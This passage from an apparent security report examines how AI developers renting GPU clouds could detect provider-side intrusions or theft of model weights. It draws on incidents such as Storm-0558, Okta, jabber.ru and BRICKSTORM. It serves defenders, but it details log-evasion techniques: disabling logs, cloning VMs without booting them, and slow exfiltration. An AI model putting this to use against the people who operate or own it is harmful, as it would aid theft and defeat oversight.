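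Neither explained how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 theories, but when the board finished its review in March 2024, the company still didn't know. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation, in which the key leaked through a file saved during a system crash. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no such file containing the key, but it took six months to correct the post. Until then, customers had good reason to think that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

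The intruder probably couldn't have kept its visits out of the log. CISA re-enacted the theft with similar tokens and the same programming interface, and concluded that the group could not read the email without creating MailItemsAccessed entries. The group would have needed some control over Microsoft's logging to delete those entries afterwards, and the board reports no sign of that. It might have found it easier to turn the logging off in advance. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) warns that intruders are known to disable logs, and explains how to check whether someone has changed the settings.

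An intruder could steal a checkpoint in the same way, by stealing a neocloud's signing key and downloading the checkpoint through the normal storage interface under the name of the customer's training job. The storage log would record the download, perhaps with an unfamiliar address or program, but several GPU clouds leave that log off or offer it only on request. A customer without the log would be in the Commerce Department's position. Even a customer that noticed as quickly as the State Department did would probably be too late to stop the theft, because copying the weights can take only minutes.

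### What changed afterwards

The board wanted cloud service providers (CSPs) to stop charging extra for security logs. Under its recommended minimum standard, all access to customers' business data, "including access by the CSP itself", would produce a log entry that the customer could read for free. Providers would keep the entries for at least six months. The board also asked FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, to require such logs.

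This recommendation goes further than anything the big GPU clouds offer as standard. If "all access" includes an administrator reading a checkpoint straight from the storage servers, the tenant would get a log entry for it. Google's staff access log comes closest, but it leaves out access by automated systems and access under secret legal orders.

The board separately advised providers to keep their own logs of all access to their signing keys, analyse them continuously, and retain them for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. Such logs might have helped explain how Storm-0558 got its key. Microsoft suspects the theft goes back to an intrusion in 2021, two years before anyone noticed the forged tokens.

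Microsoft has done much of what the board asked on price. In July 2023, before the board's review began, it promised in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* to give standard customers detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log previously limited to premium customers. It also doubled the default storage period to 180 days. Federal agencies got the logs in February 2024, and CISA says the worldwide rollout finished that June. In early 2025, customers still had to turn on two of the logs by hand, and those on some of the cheaper licences had to turn on all auditing that way.

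Microsoft also now keeps security logs from its identity systems for two years, which it says covers the whole life of its current signing keys, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. Customers don't receive these logs.

The free logs cover email, shared documents and Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service. They don't cover Azure's GPU machines, where customers still have to configure their own storage logs. They record only activity through the customer's accounts, so they don't meet the part of the recommendation about the provider's own access.

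The board was the main advocate for that part, but the Trump administration removed all of its members, as SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported. In May 2026, the government then replaced its own 2021 logging rules, which had required agencies to keep Microsoft's audit logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cheaper storage. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies missed the 2023 deadline for meeting the old rules as a whole.

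*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) cut the minimum retention to six months of searchable logs and one year in total. Agencies must be able to tell who read, changed or destroyed data, including on systems that other companies run for them. CISA followed in August with a technical guide, which it encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use too (Help Net Security, *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*). But the memo places its duties on agencies and doesn't require cloud companies to give anyone logs by default. An agency that wants a record of its provider's own access has to negotiate for one, as an AI developer does.

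### Okta's customers raise the alarm

Okta runs login systems for more than 18,000 businesses. When a customer reports a fault, Okta's support staff may ask for a HAR file, a recording of what the customer's browser sent and received. The file can contain a session token, which keeps a user logged in. Anyone who copies the token can take over that session without a password.

Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, reported that an intruder could read files belonging to 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October 2023. Bradbury was Okta's chief security officer. The intruder used tokens from the files to hijack sessions at five of these customers, and three of the five published what they had seen:

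- On 29 September, the password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta. An employee had received an email about a list of administrators that they hadn't asked for.
- On 2 October, the security company BeyondTrust caught someone trying to use one of its Okta administrator accounts and told Okta. The intruder had used a file within 30 minutes of BeyondTrust uploading it, according to The Stack.
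- On 18 October, the network company Cloudflare found that someone had taken over two of its employees' Okta accounts. Cloudflare says it detected this more than 24 hours before Okta notified it.

Okta told its customers about the breach on 19 October, almost three weeks after 1Password's report. Before then, it had assured 1Password that nobody had gained unauthorised access on Okta's side. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach* reports that 1Password then focused on the employee who had uploaded the file. BeyondTrust's chief technology officer, Marc Maiffret, told Cybersecurity Dive that he had felt "a little bit like a crazy person" while waiting for Okta to confirm the breach.

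Okta had a record of the theft, but it first searched the logs of who had opened support cases. The intruder had gone directly to the list of files, which produced a different kind of log entry. On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave Okta a suspicious network address, which led Okta to the account the intruder was misusing, according to Vumetric's *Okta breach post mortem reveals weaknesses exploited by attackers* (2023). If BeyondTrust had been able to search Okta's file log for its own uploads, it might have found the theft on 2 October. This is good evidence for giving tenants provider-side logs, because a customer often knows which file or which half hour to look at.

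The intruder had little chance of hiding the logins that exposed it. It had broken into the support system, but a separate service recorded logins to customers' accounts, and the customers had their own security tools.

However, the customers noticed only because the intruder came back and used what it had stolen against them. The other 129 had no hijacked sessions, so their own records probably showed nothing. Stolen model weights are more like those 129 customers' files, because a thief can run a copied model on another company's machines and never touch the developer's accounts again.

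### The expired certificate at jabber.ru

In 2023, the operators of jabber.ru, a Russian chat service, found an interception inside the networks of their two hosting companies. They rented a dedicated server from Hetzner in Germany and virtual machines from Linode. Akamai, now one of Anthropic's suppliers, had bought Linode in 2022.

Users' connections to the service were encrypted. To read the messages, someone had placed a machine in the path of the traffic and obtained certificates, the signed files that prove a server's identity, in jabber.ru's name. The certificates came from Let's Encrypt, which issues them automatically to anyone who appears to control a website. The machine accepted each user's connection, decrypted the messages, encrypted them again and passed them to the real server, so the connection looked normal at both ends.

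On 16 October 2023, people connecting to jabber.ru got a warning that its certificate had expired. The expired certificate was from Let's Encrypt, whose certificates last 90 days, and nobody had renewed it. The administrator checked the server and found that its own certificates were all valid. Further tests showed that connections were being altered on their way to the server.

Two other records then helped to date the interception:

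- Certificate companies enter the certificates they issue in public logs, which anyone can search. The logs contained certificates for jabber.ru that its operators had never requested, some of them from April.
- The Hetzner server's kernel log showed that its network link had gone down for 19 seconds on 18 July. Let's Encrypt had issued new false certificates the same day.

ValdikSS, a researcher who helped investigate, concluded that the interception had lasted at least 90 days and perhaps six months. ValdikSS suspected that the authorities had ordered the two companies to set it up, which would explain why it appeared at both. The interception stopped soon after the operators started asking questions, and neither company gave them a log of what had changed on its network. If the authorities did order it, a staff access log might not have helped either, since Google and Microsoft both make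 exceptions in theirs for legal orders.

Whoever did this couldn't have altered the records that exposed it, because the kernel log was on the operators' own server and other organisations ran the public certificate logs. But the discovery took luck. People rarely investigate a 19-second network fault that fixes itself, and if someone had renewed the certificate in time, the interception might have gone on for much longer. The operators could have found the interception in April by monitoring the public logs for their own name, which costs little or nothing.

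Of the three cases from 2023, this one is the closest to a GPU cloud, because it involved rented servers and the provider's network. Interception in a GPU cloud could be even harder to notice, because someone who controls a switch or a DPU could copy the unencrypted traffic between GPUs without using a false certificate or changing anything that reaches the host.

### Planted links in 2026

The best recent example at AI companies is the prompt theft that Dragos exposed with its planted links and logins. Dragos held the record of each use, so the intruders couldn't have changed it. More careful thieves could have avoided creating a record by not using the links and logins. A thief who copies model weights has no reason to contact the developer, but the developer could put false login details next to its checkpoints, in the hope that an intruder who copied the whole directory would try them.

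Oracle's 2025 breach became public when the hacker put the data up for sale. No customer is known to have detected it from their logs.

### Which break-ins customers can see

| Case | What gave the intruder away | Who held the record | Could the intruder have altered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | An unexpected program reading email | Microsoft, which supplied it to State | Probably not; it couldn't read email without creating an entry |
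| Okta, 2023 | Strange activity in customers' accounts | The customers, and Okta's login service | Probably not; it had broken into a different system |
| jabber.ru, 2023 | An expired certificate, public certificate logs and a lost link | The operators and outside organisations | No |
| AI services, 2026 | Use of planted links and logins | Dragos | No, but it could have avoided creating one |

A compromised provider's records can therefore expose the compromise, as long as the intruder hasn't taken over the system that writes them. Storm-0558 could open essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's service, but it still left a log entry each time it read one. Large providers run many separate systems, and access to one doesn't necessarily give an intruder control of another's logs.

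Customers have the best chance of noticing a compromise first when the intruder has to come through an interface that customers can log. Intruders using forged tokens, stolen sessions or stolen access keys have to do this, even if the theft behind them happened deep inside the provider. Customers may also notice if the intruder has to change something on the customer's side, such as a certificate or a network connection, although such a change usually looks like an ordinary fault.

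None of the four intruders was caught reading a disk on the storage servers, copying memory through a hypervisor or duplicating network traffic. Nobody can use these cases to estimate how many thefts customers miss, because the cases became public when somebody noticed them, and customers can't see a theft that happens below their interface.

For those thefts, the tenant needs a log from the provider, and it matters how quickly the entries leave the provider's systems. If the feed is as fast as Oracle's keystroke log, an intruder who turns to the log a few minutes after breaking in can't retract the entries already sent. An intruder who takes over the logging system first could still prevent entries from being written.

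## What a developer could notice during a training run

A hypothetical developer trains a trillion-parameter model on 10,000 rented GPUs for 90 days. It has turned on every log the provider offers and sends copies to a SIEM on another company's machines. It keeps the encryption key for its checkpoints outside the provider's systems and checks attestation whenever a host starts. Few tenants do all of this, so the run is close to the best case for noticing the provider's activity.

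Someone on the provider's side could log in to a host with the tenant's approval, log in without it, read a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor, copy a checkpoint from the storage servers, leave altered firmware on a host, or break into the provider's monitoring system. Some of these acts create a log entry that the tenant can read. Others leave only indirect signs, such as an unexplained restart or a lost network link, which are also common in ordinary training runs.

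### What goes wrong in an ordinary run

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and that hardware caused 78 percent of them. At that rate the imagined run, on 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each, would stop about three times a day and about 260 times in all. Meta's Llama 3 training in 2024 had a higher rate, with 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). That rate would mean about 430 interruptions for the imagined run. A thief who has to restart one host can therefore hide the restart among several hundred ordinary failures.

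Hosts also commonly stop, restart and then work perfectly, though this might look more suspicious than a broken part. *Leto* (2026), a paper about recovering from such failures, reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training programs could resolve 73 percent of failures.

Network links fail often at this scale. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average. With a tenth as many links, the imagined run would lose one about every 4.4 hours, or nearly 500 in 90 days. At jabber.ru, a 19-second link drop helped to date the interception, but in this run a similar drop would be hard to pick out among the other failures. Slowdowns are no better as evidence, because congestion also causes them,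 and those slowdowns last 72 minutes on average.

A developer can infer little even from the provider's decision to remove a host. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 GPUs over 55 days, explains that operators remove hosts because of confirmed faults, poor performance or caution.

These signs are more useful when the tenant compares them with other evidence. For example, it could ask the provider for the repair ticket behind every restart and use software to match about 260 tickets against its own records. A host that restarted without a ticket shortly before someone requested the checkpoint key would be worth investigating.

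### Staff logins

An approved login is the easiest of the six events to see. At CoreWeave, the tenant sees the request and approval in real time, but gets the employee's typed commands only on request and up to 24 hours later. The provider holds the full record. The tenant needs a working SIEM, because CoreWeave warns that it may be unable to resend logs it has already forwarded.

CoreWeave's staff typically log in to physical servers under the account name "acc", so a tenant can easily check for unapproved logins. Every "acc" login in a host's log should fall within the eight hours after an approval, and any that doesn't should raise an alarm. CoreWeave also says its staff never impersonate particular people at the customer, so a login in the name of one of the tenant's engineers can't be a support visit.

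The check will produce a few false alarms unless the tenant also records any emergency approvals it gave by Slack or email. Each host has to send its login entries elsewhere within seconds, before someone with root can delete them.

More importantly, the check covers only logins to an operating system that the tenant can monitor. If an engineer logs in to the host underneath a tenant's virtual machine, the entry goes into the host's log. A login to the baseboard management controller (BMC) goes into the BMC's log. The provider keeps both logs. If the engineer uses the BMC to start the server from another disk, the tenant sees a host disappear and come back.

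### Reading memory from the hypervisor

The operating system in a virtual machine cannot reliably detect the hypervisor copying its memory. Two documented cases illustrate how little evidence an intruder at that level leaves for the virtual machine's users.

The first began with a Chinese espionage group that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, calls UNC3886. Marvi, Slaybaugh and colleagues (2023), in *VMware ESXi Zero-Day Used by Chinese Espionage Actor*, reported that the group had taken over servers running ESXi, VMware's hypervisor, at several organisations. It then used a previously unknown flaw in VMware Tools, a helper program inside each virtual machine that carries out tasks for the hypervisor. Such tasks normally require a login to the virtual machine, but the flaw let the group run commands inside it and copy files out without one.

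The Windows and Linux machines recorded no login, and by default the hypervisor recorded nothing. The group also used a channel between the hypervisor and its virtual machines that common network monitoring tools don't show. On some systems it turned off logging or deleted the entries about itself. A security team that recorded every program launch as well as logins might still have noticed commands that no logged-in user had started.

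VMware's *VMSA-2023-0013* (2023) rates the flaw's severity 3.9 out of 10, or "low", because an attacker needs full control of the hypervisor first. This is reasonable for a company that runs its own hypervisors, since an attacker with that much control can already do great damage. But for a cloud tenant, someone else controls the hypervisor from the start, and the login log is one of the few records the tenant has.

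With the fix, according to VMware's *CVE-2023-20867 & VMSA-2023-0013* (2023), the program now writes a message about an unsupported type of credential to its log inside the virtual machine. The log stays on that machine unless the tenant forwards it.

But an intruder can steal from a virtual machine without doing anything inside it. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a suspected Chinese campaign that used malware called BRICKSTORM. In at least two cases, the intruders reached the server that manages an organisation's virtual machines and used it to clone important ones, such as password vaults. They never started the clones, so the security software inside never ran. They could take the files they wanted from a clone's disk and then delete the clone.

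Yoder and colleagues print an example from the management server's log. Someone ordered a clone of a running machine at 03:37, the server finished it at 03:42, and someone deleted it shortly after 04:05. The original machine's own log would not show the copy, because the original kept running. In a rented cloud, the provider holds the management server's log, so a tenant learns of the copy only if the provider shares the entries.

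The provider might not have a full record either. Carrera (2026), in *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware*, warns that VMware's management server doesn't send a remote copy of commands typed at its command line. An intruder who uses the command line leaves less evidence than one who uses the normal interface.

CISA, NSA and Cyber Centre's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025) describes another case, in which intruders already inside the victim's network stole the login of a company that managed systems for the victim and used it to reach the management server. They had access from April 2024 until at least 3 September 2025, and they also exported cryptographic keys from a login server. The investigators' data didn't show how the intruders had first broken in.

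Operators, too, can find such intruders through indirect signs. Mandiant used old records of a program crashing to work out how UNC3886 had first entered some management servers. According to VMware's *Protecting vSphere From Specialized Malware*, unauthorised software also makes a host differ from its approved configuration, and a restart lets the hardware check the software again. A tenant doesn't normally receive any of these records, but they would be good ones to ask for, because a list of hosts that failed a configuration check reveals little about other customers.

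The UNC3886 and BRICKSTORM reports don't name a GPU cloud among the victims, and other hypervisors keep different logs. AWS says its hypervisor has no command line. Confidential computing is the best protection for the imagined run, since someone who copies encrypted memory can't read the weights, but the tenant still wouldn't know that anyone had tried.

### Copying a checkpoint from the storage servers

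A read made directly from the disks probably won't appear in the storage log that CoreWeave offers its tenants, and the provider keeps any other record of it.

The tenant's best sign that someone is trying to open a checkpoint is a request to the tenant's own key manager for that checkpoint's key. Carrera recommends keeping the keys to important virtual machines on a separate server too, so that someone who clones a disk can't open the copy.

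A training job mostly reads checkpoints to reload the model after an interruption. In the imagined run, that would happen about three times a day, and the tenant's scheduler would record each restart. If someone requests the key to a checkpoint while the job is running normally, the tenant's records should contain another explanation, such as a team testing the latest version of the model. Without one, the request is a strong sign of theft, and probably a better one than any restart or lost link.

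A capable thief may get the key some other way, such as from the memory of the tenant's hosts, which hold it while they read or write a checkpoint. The BRICKSTORM intruders looked for keys and passwords at several victims. If the thief has both the key and the files, the tenant may never see an unusual request.

### Firmware left on a server

In 2018, the firmware security company Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from SoftLayer, IBM's cloud. Its researchers harmlessly changed a single bit in a text comment in the BMC's firmware and added an administrator account. They returned the server and later rented the same machine from a different SoftLayer account, recognising it by its serial number.

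IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware in place. A new customer who checked the list of BMC accounts would have found nothing wrong. The BMC's old logs and main password also carried over. Eclypsium named the weakness Cloudborne and published it in February 2019, almost six months after first telling IBM.

IBM responded by rewriting the firmware on every BMC before giving the server to another customer, even if the BMC reported an up-to-date version. It also began erasing the BMC's logs and changing its passwords, according to The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019). IBM found no sign that anyone had used the weakness maliciously.

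IBM called the problem low severity. Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10, because a BMC can read the host's files and memory and send data over an outside network. Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but its higher score seems more accurate for a company with a valuable model in memory. Because of the BMC's access, a customer who rents bare metal still faces the risk of someone reading memory from below the operating system.

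Erasing the logs protects the previous customer, whose activity the next customer could otherwise read, but it can also destroy evidence. If a customer finds altered firmware in June, the entries that might show who installed it in March will be gone unless the provider saved them first. The provider should copy BMC logs to its own archive before it cleans a server.

In the imagined run, attestation at startup would catch altered firmware in the parts it covers, which often don't include the BMC. A change made during the run could go unnoticed for much longer, because the tenant measures most firmware only when a host starts. At 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, each server would cause one about every 435 days on average. If failures occur at random, about four in five servers would cause none during the 90 days. Many of the others would need only a restart of their training programs,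 not of the whole machine.

The tenant could solve this by restarting hosts on purpose. To check every host once during the run, it would have to restart about 14 a day. Since the job stops about three times a day anyway, it could restart five hosts at each stop.

Someone might also use altered firmware to change the model instead of copying it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes a way to make training repeatable, so that separate runs produce equivalent checkpoints after the same number of steps. A tenant with this setup could repeat a short stretch of training on other hosts and compare the results. This might reveal tampering, but not theft, because copying the weights doesn't change them.

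### An intruder in the monitoring system

SemiAnalysis's testers found that the credential behind one provider's dashboard could read every customer's metrics. If an intruder used that credential, the only record would probably be in the monitoring system's access log, which the provider holds. The tenant would see no restart, key request or failed attestation, and would learn of the intrusion from a breach notice, if at all.

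The metrics that Nanos and colleagues could read wouldn't give a thief the weights, but they could show when a customer's job stopped and reloaded a checkpoint. A request for a key would look much more normal at that moment than at other times.

The tenant is more likely to notice an intruder who can also change the metrics, because it can read many of the same values on its own hosts and compare them with the provider's dashboard. If a GPU looks idle in one place and busy in the other, that could mean tampering, though a broken sensor or a delay is more likely. If the intruder only reads the metrics, the tenant can do little except give its projects and directories names that reveal nothing.

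### The six events by type of rental

The table applies to a tenant who has taken the precautions described at the start. "At once" means within seconds, if the host forwards its log entries immediately. Several cells are inferences from how these systems normally work.

| Event | Who holds the fullest record | Virtual machine | Managed Kubernetes on dedicated servers | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
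| Approved staff login | Provider; tenant on bare metal | Google: reason and resource. Azure: request and answer | CoreWeave: request in real time; typed commands on request, within 24 hours | Login and commands in the tenant's host log, at once |
| Staff login outside the approved route | Whoever runs the system they log in to | At once if inside the virtual machine; nothing if on the host beneath | At once, if the tenant has root and forwards the host's log | At once for the operating system; a restart or nothing for the BMC |
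| Memory read from the hypervisor | Provider | Nothing dependable | Usually no hypervisor; a read through the BMC probably leaves no sign | No hypervisor; a read through the BMC probably leaves no sign |
| Checkpoint copied from the storage servers | Provider | Key request, if the thief needs the tenant's key | Key request, if the thief needs the tenant's key | Same, or the tenant's own log if it runs the storage |
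| Altered firmware | Provider; tenant for its own attestation results | Usually nothing about the host's firmware | Failed attestation at the next start, if the tenant can run the check | Failed attestation at the next start, for the parts it covers |
| Intruder in the monitoring system | Provider | Nothing before a breach notice | Nothing before a breach notice | Nothing before a breach notice |

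Bare metal helps a tenant most in noticing logins, but doesn't help it notice an intruder in the monitoring system. Managed Kubernetes falls in between, and a tenant renting it should ask whether it gets root on the hosts and may install its own logging there.

### How quickly the weights could leave

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any real theft. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second can move them in

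16,000 gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 160 seconds.

Copying the weights would probably take longer in practice, because the disks might be slower than the link and other traffic would share the link. The next table shows how much of the weights a thief could copy at full speed before the tenant receives each kind of record.

| Record | Delay | Share of the weights copied |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's keystroke log, which doesn't cover rented GPU machines | Typically within 30 seconds | Up to 19% |
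| AWS storage log, if the thief uses the normal interface | About 5 minutes on average | All |
| CoreWeave storage log, if the thief uses the normal interface | Up to about 15 minutes | All |
| CoreWeave record of an employee's typed commands | Up to 24 hours after the tenant asks | All |

AWS doesn't guarantee the 5 minutes, according to its *Working with CloudTrail log files*. A log entry also doesn't stop a theft by itself, so a person or program has to recognise the theft and cut the connection.

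If a log entry takes 15 minutes to arrive and the security team needs another 15 to act, the team can stop the copy only if it lasts at least 30 minutes, which requires the thief's connection to be no faster than about 9 gigabits per second. At 1 gigabit per second, the copy would take almost four and a half hours, which gives the team a good chance of stopping it. Limiting how fast data can leave the building could therefore do more to protect the weights than getting log entries slightly sooner. The tenant can set such a limit on its own hosts, but only the provider can set one on the storage servers.

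A thief might still copy the weights slowly, because a small flow of data is harder to spot. At 100 megabits per second, the copy would take about 44 hours. The thief would have to stay unnoticed all that time, while the tenant could receive the storage log many times.

Of the signs in the imagined run, a request to the key manager is the most likely to come in time to keep a thief from reading the checkpoint. A thief who needs the tenant's key has to request it before reading the checkpoint, so a refusal works even if the encrypted files were copied out hours earlier.

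### Finding out later

Learning about a theft is still very useful when it is too late to stop it, especially during a long run. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that organisations in Mandiant's 2025 investigations took a median of 14 days to detect an intruder, up from 11 the year before. If someone copied a checkpoint on day 30 of a 90-day run and the developer found out on day 44, the thief would have a model only a third of the way through its training. The developer could replace its keys and move the remaining 46 days of work to other machines.

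The 14-day figure covers all kinds of intrusion, and those in hidden layers take longer to detect. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to long intrusions, often by people who hide in devices that don't produce normal security records. In the BRICKSTORM campaign, Yoder and colleagues found that intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average. If the thief in the imagined run stayed undetected that long, the developer would find out 11 months after training ended, and the thief would have had plenty of time to take the finished model too.

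By then, many of the logs would also be gone. In many of the BRICKSTORM investigations, the organisations no longer had records of how the intruders got in. The free 90-day histories from AWS and Microsoft would have expired, as would Oracle's 365-day history. Google's 400-day history would leave the developer one week to save the earliest entries. In several cases, the intruders had already removed their malware from the running systems, and investigators found it only in old backups. A developer should therefore keep logs, old system images and attestation results for at least two years.
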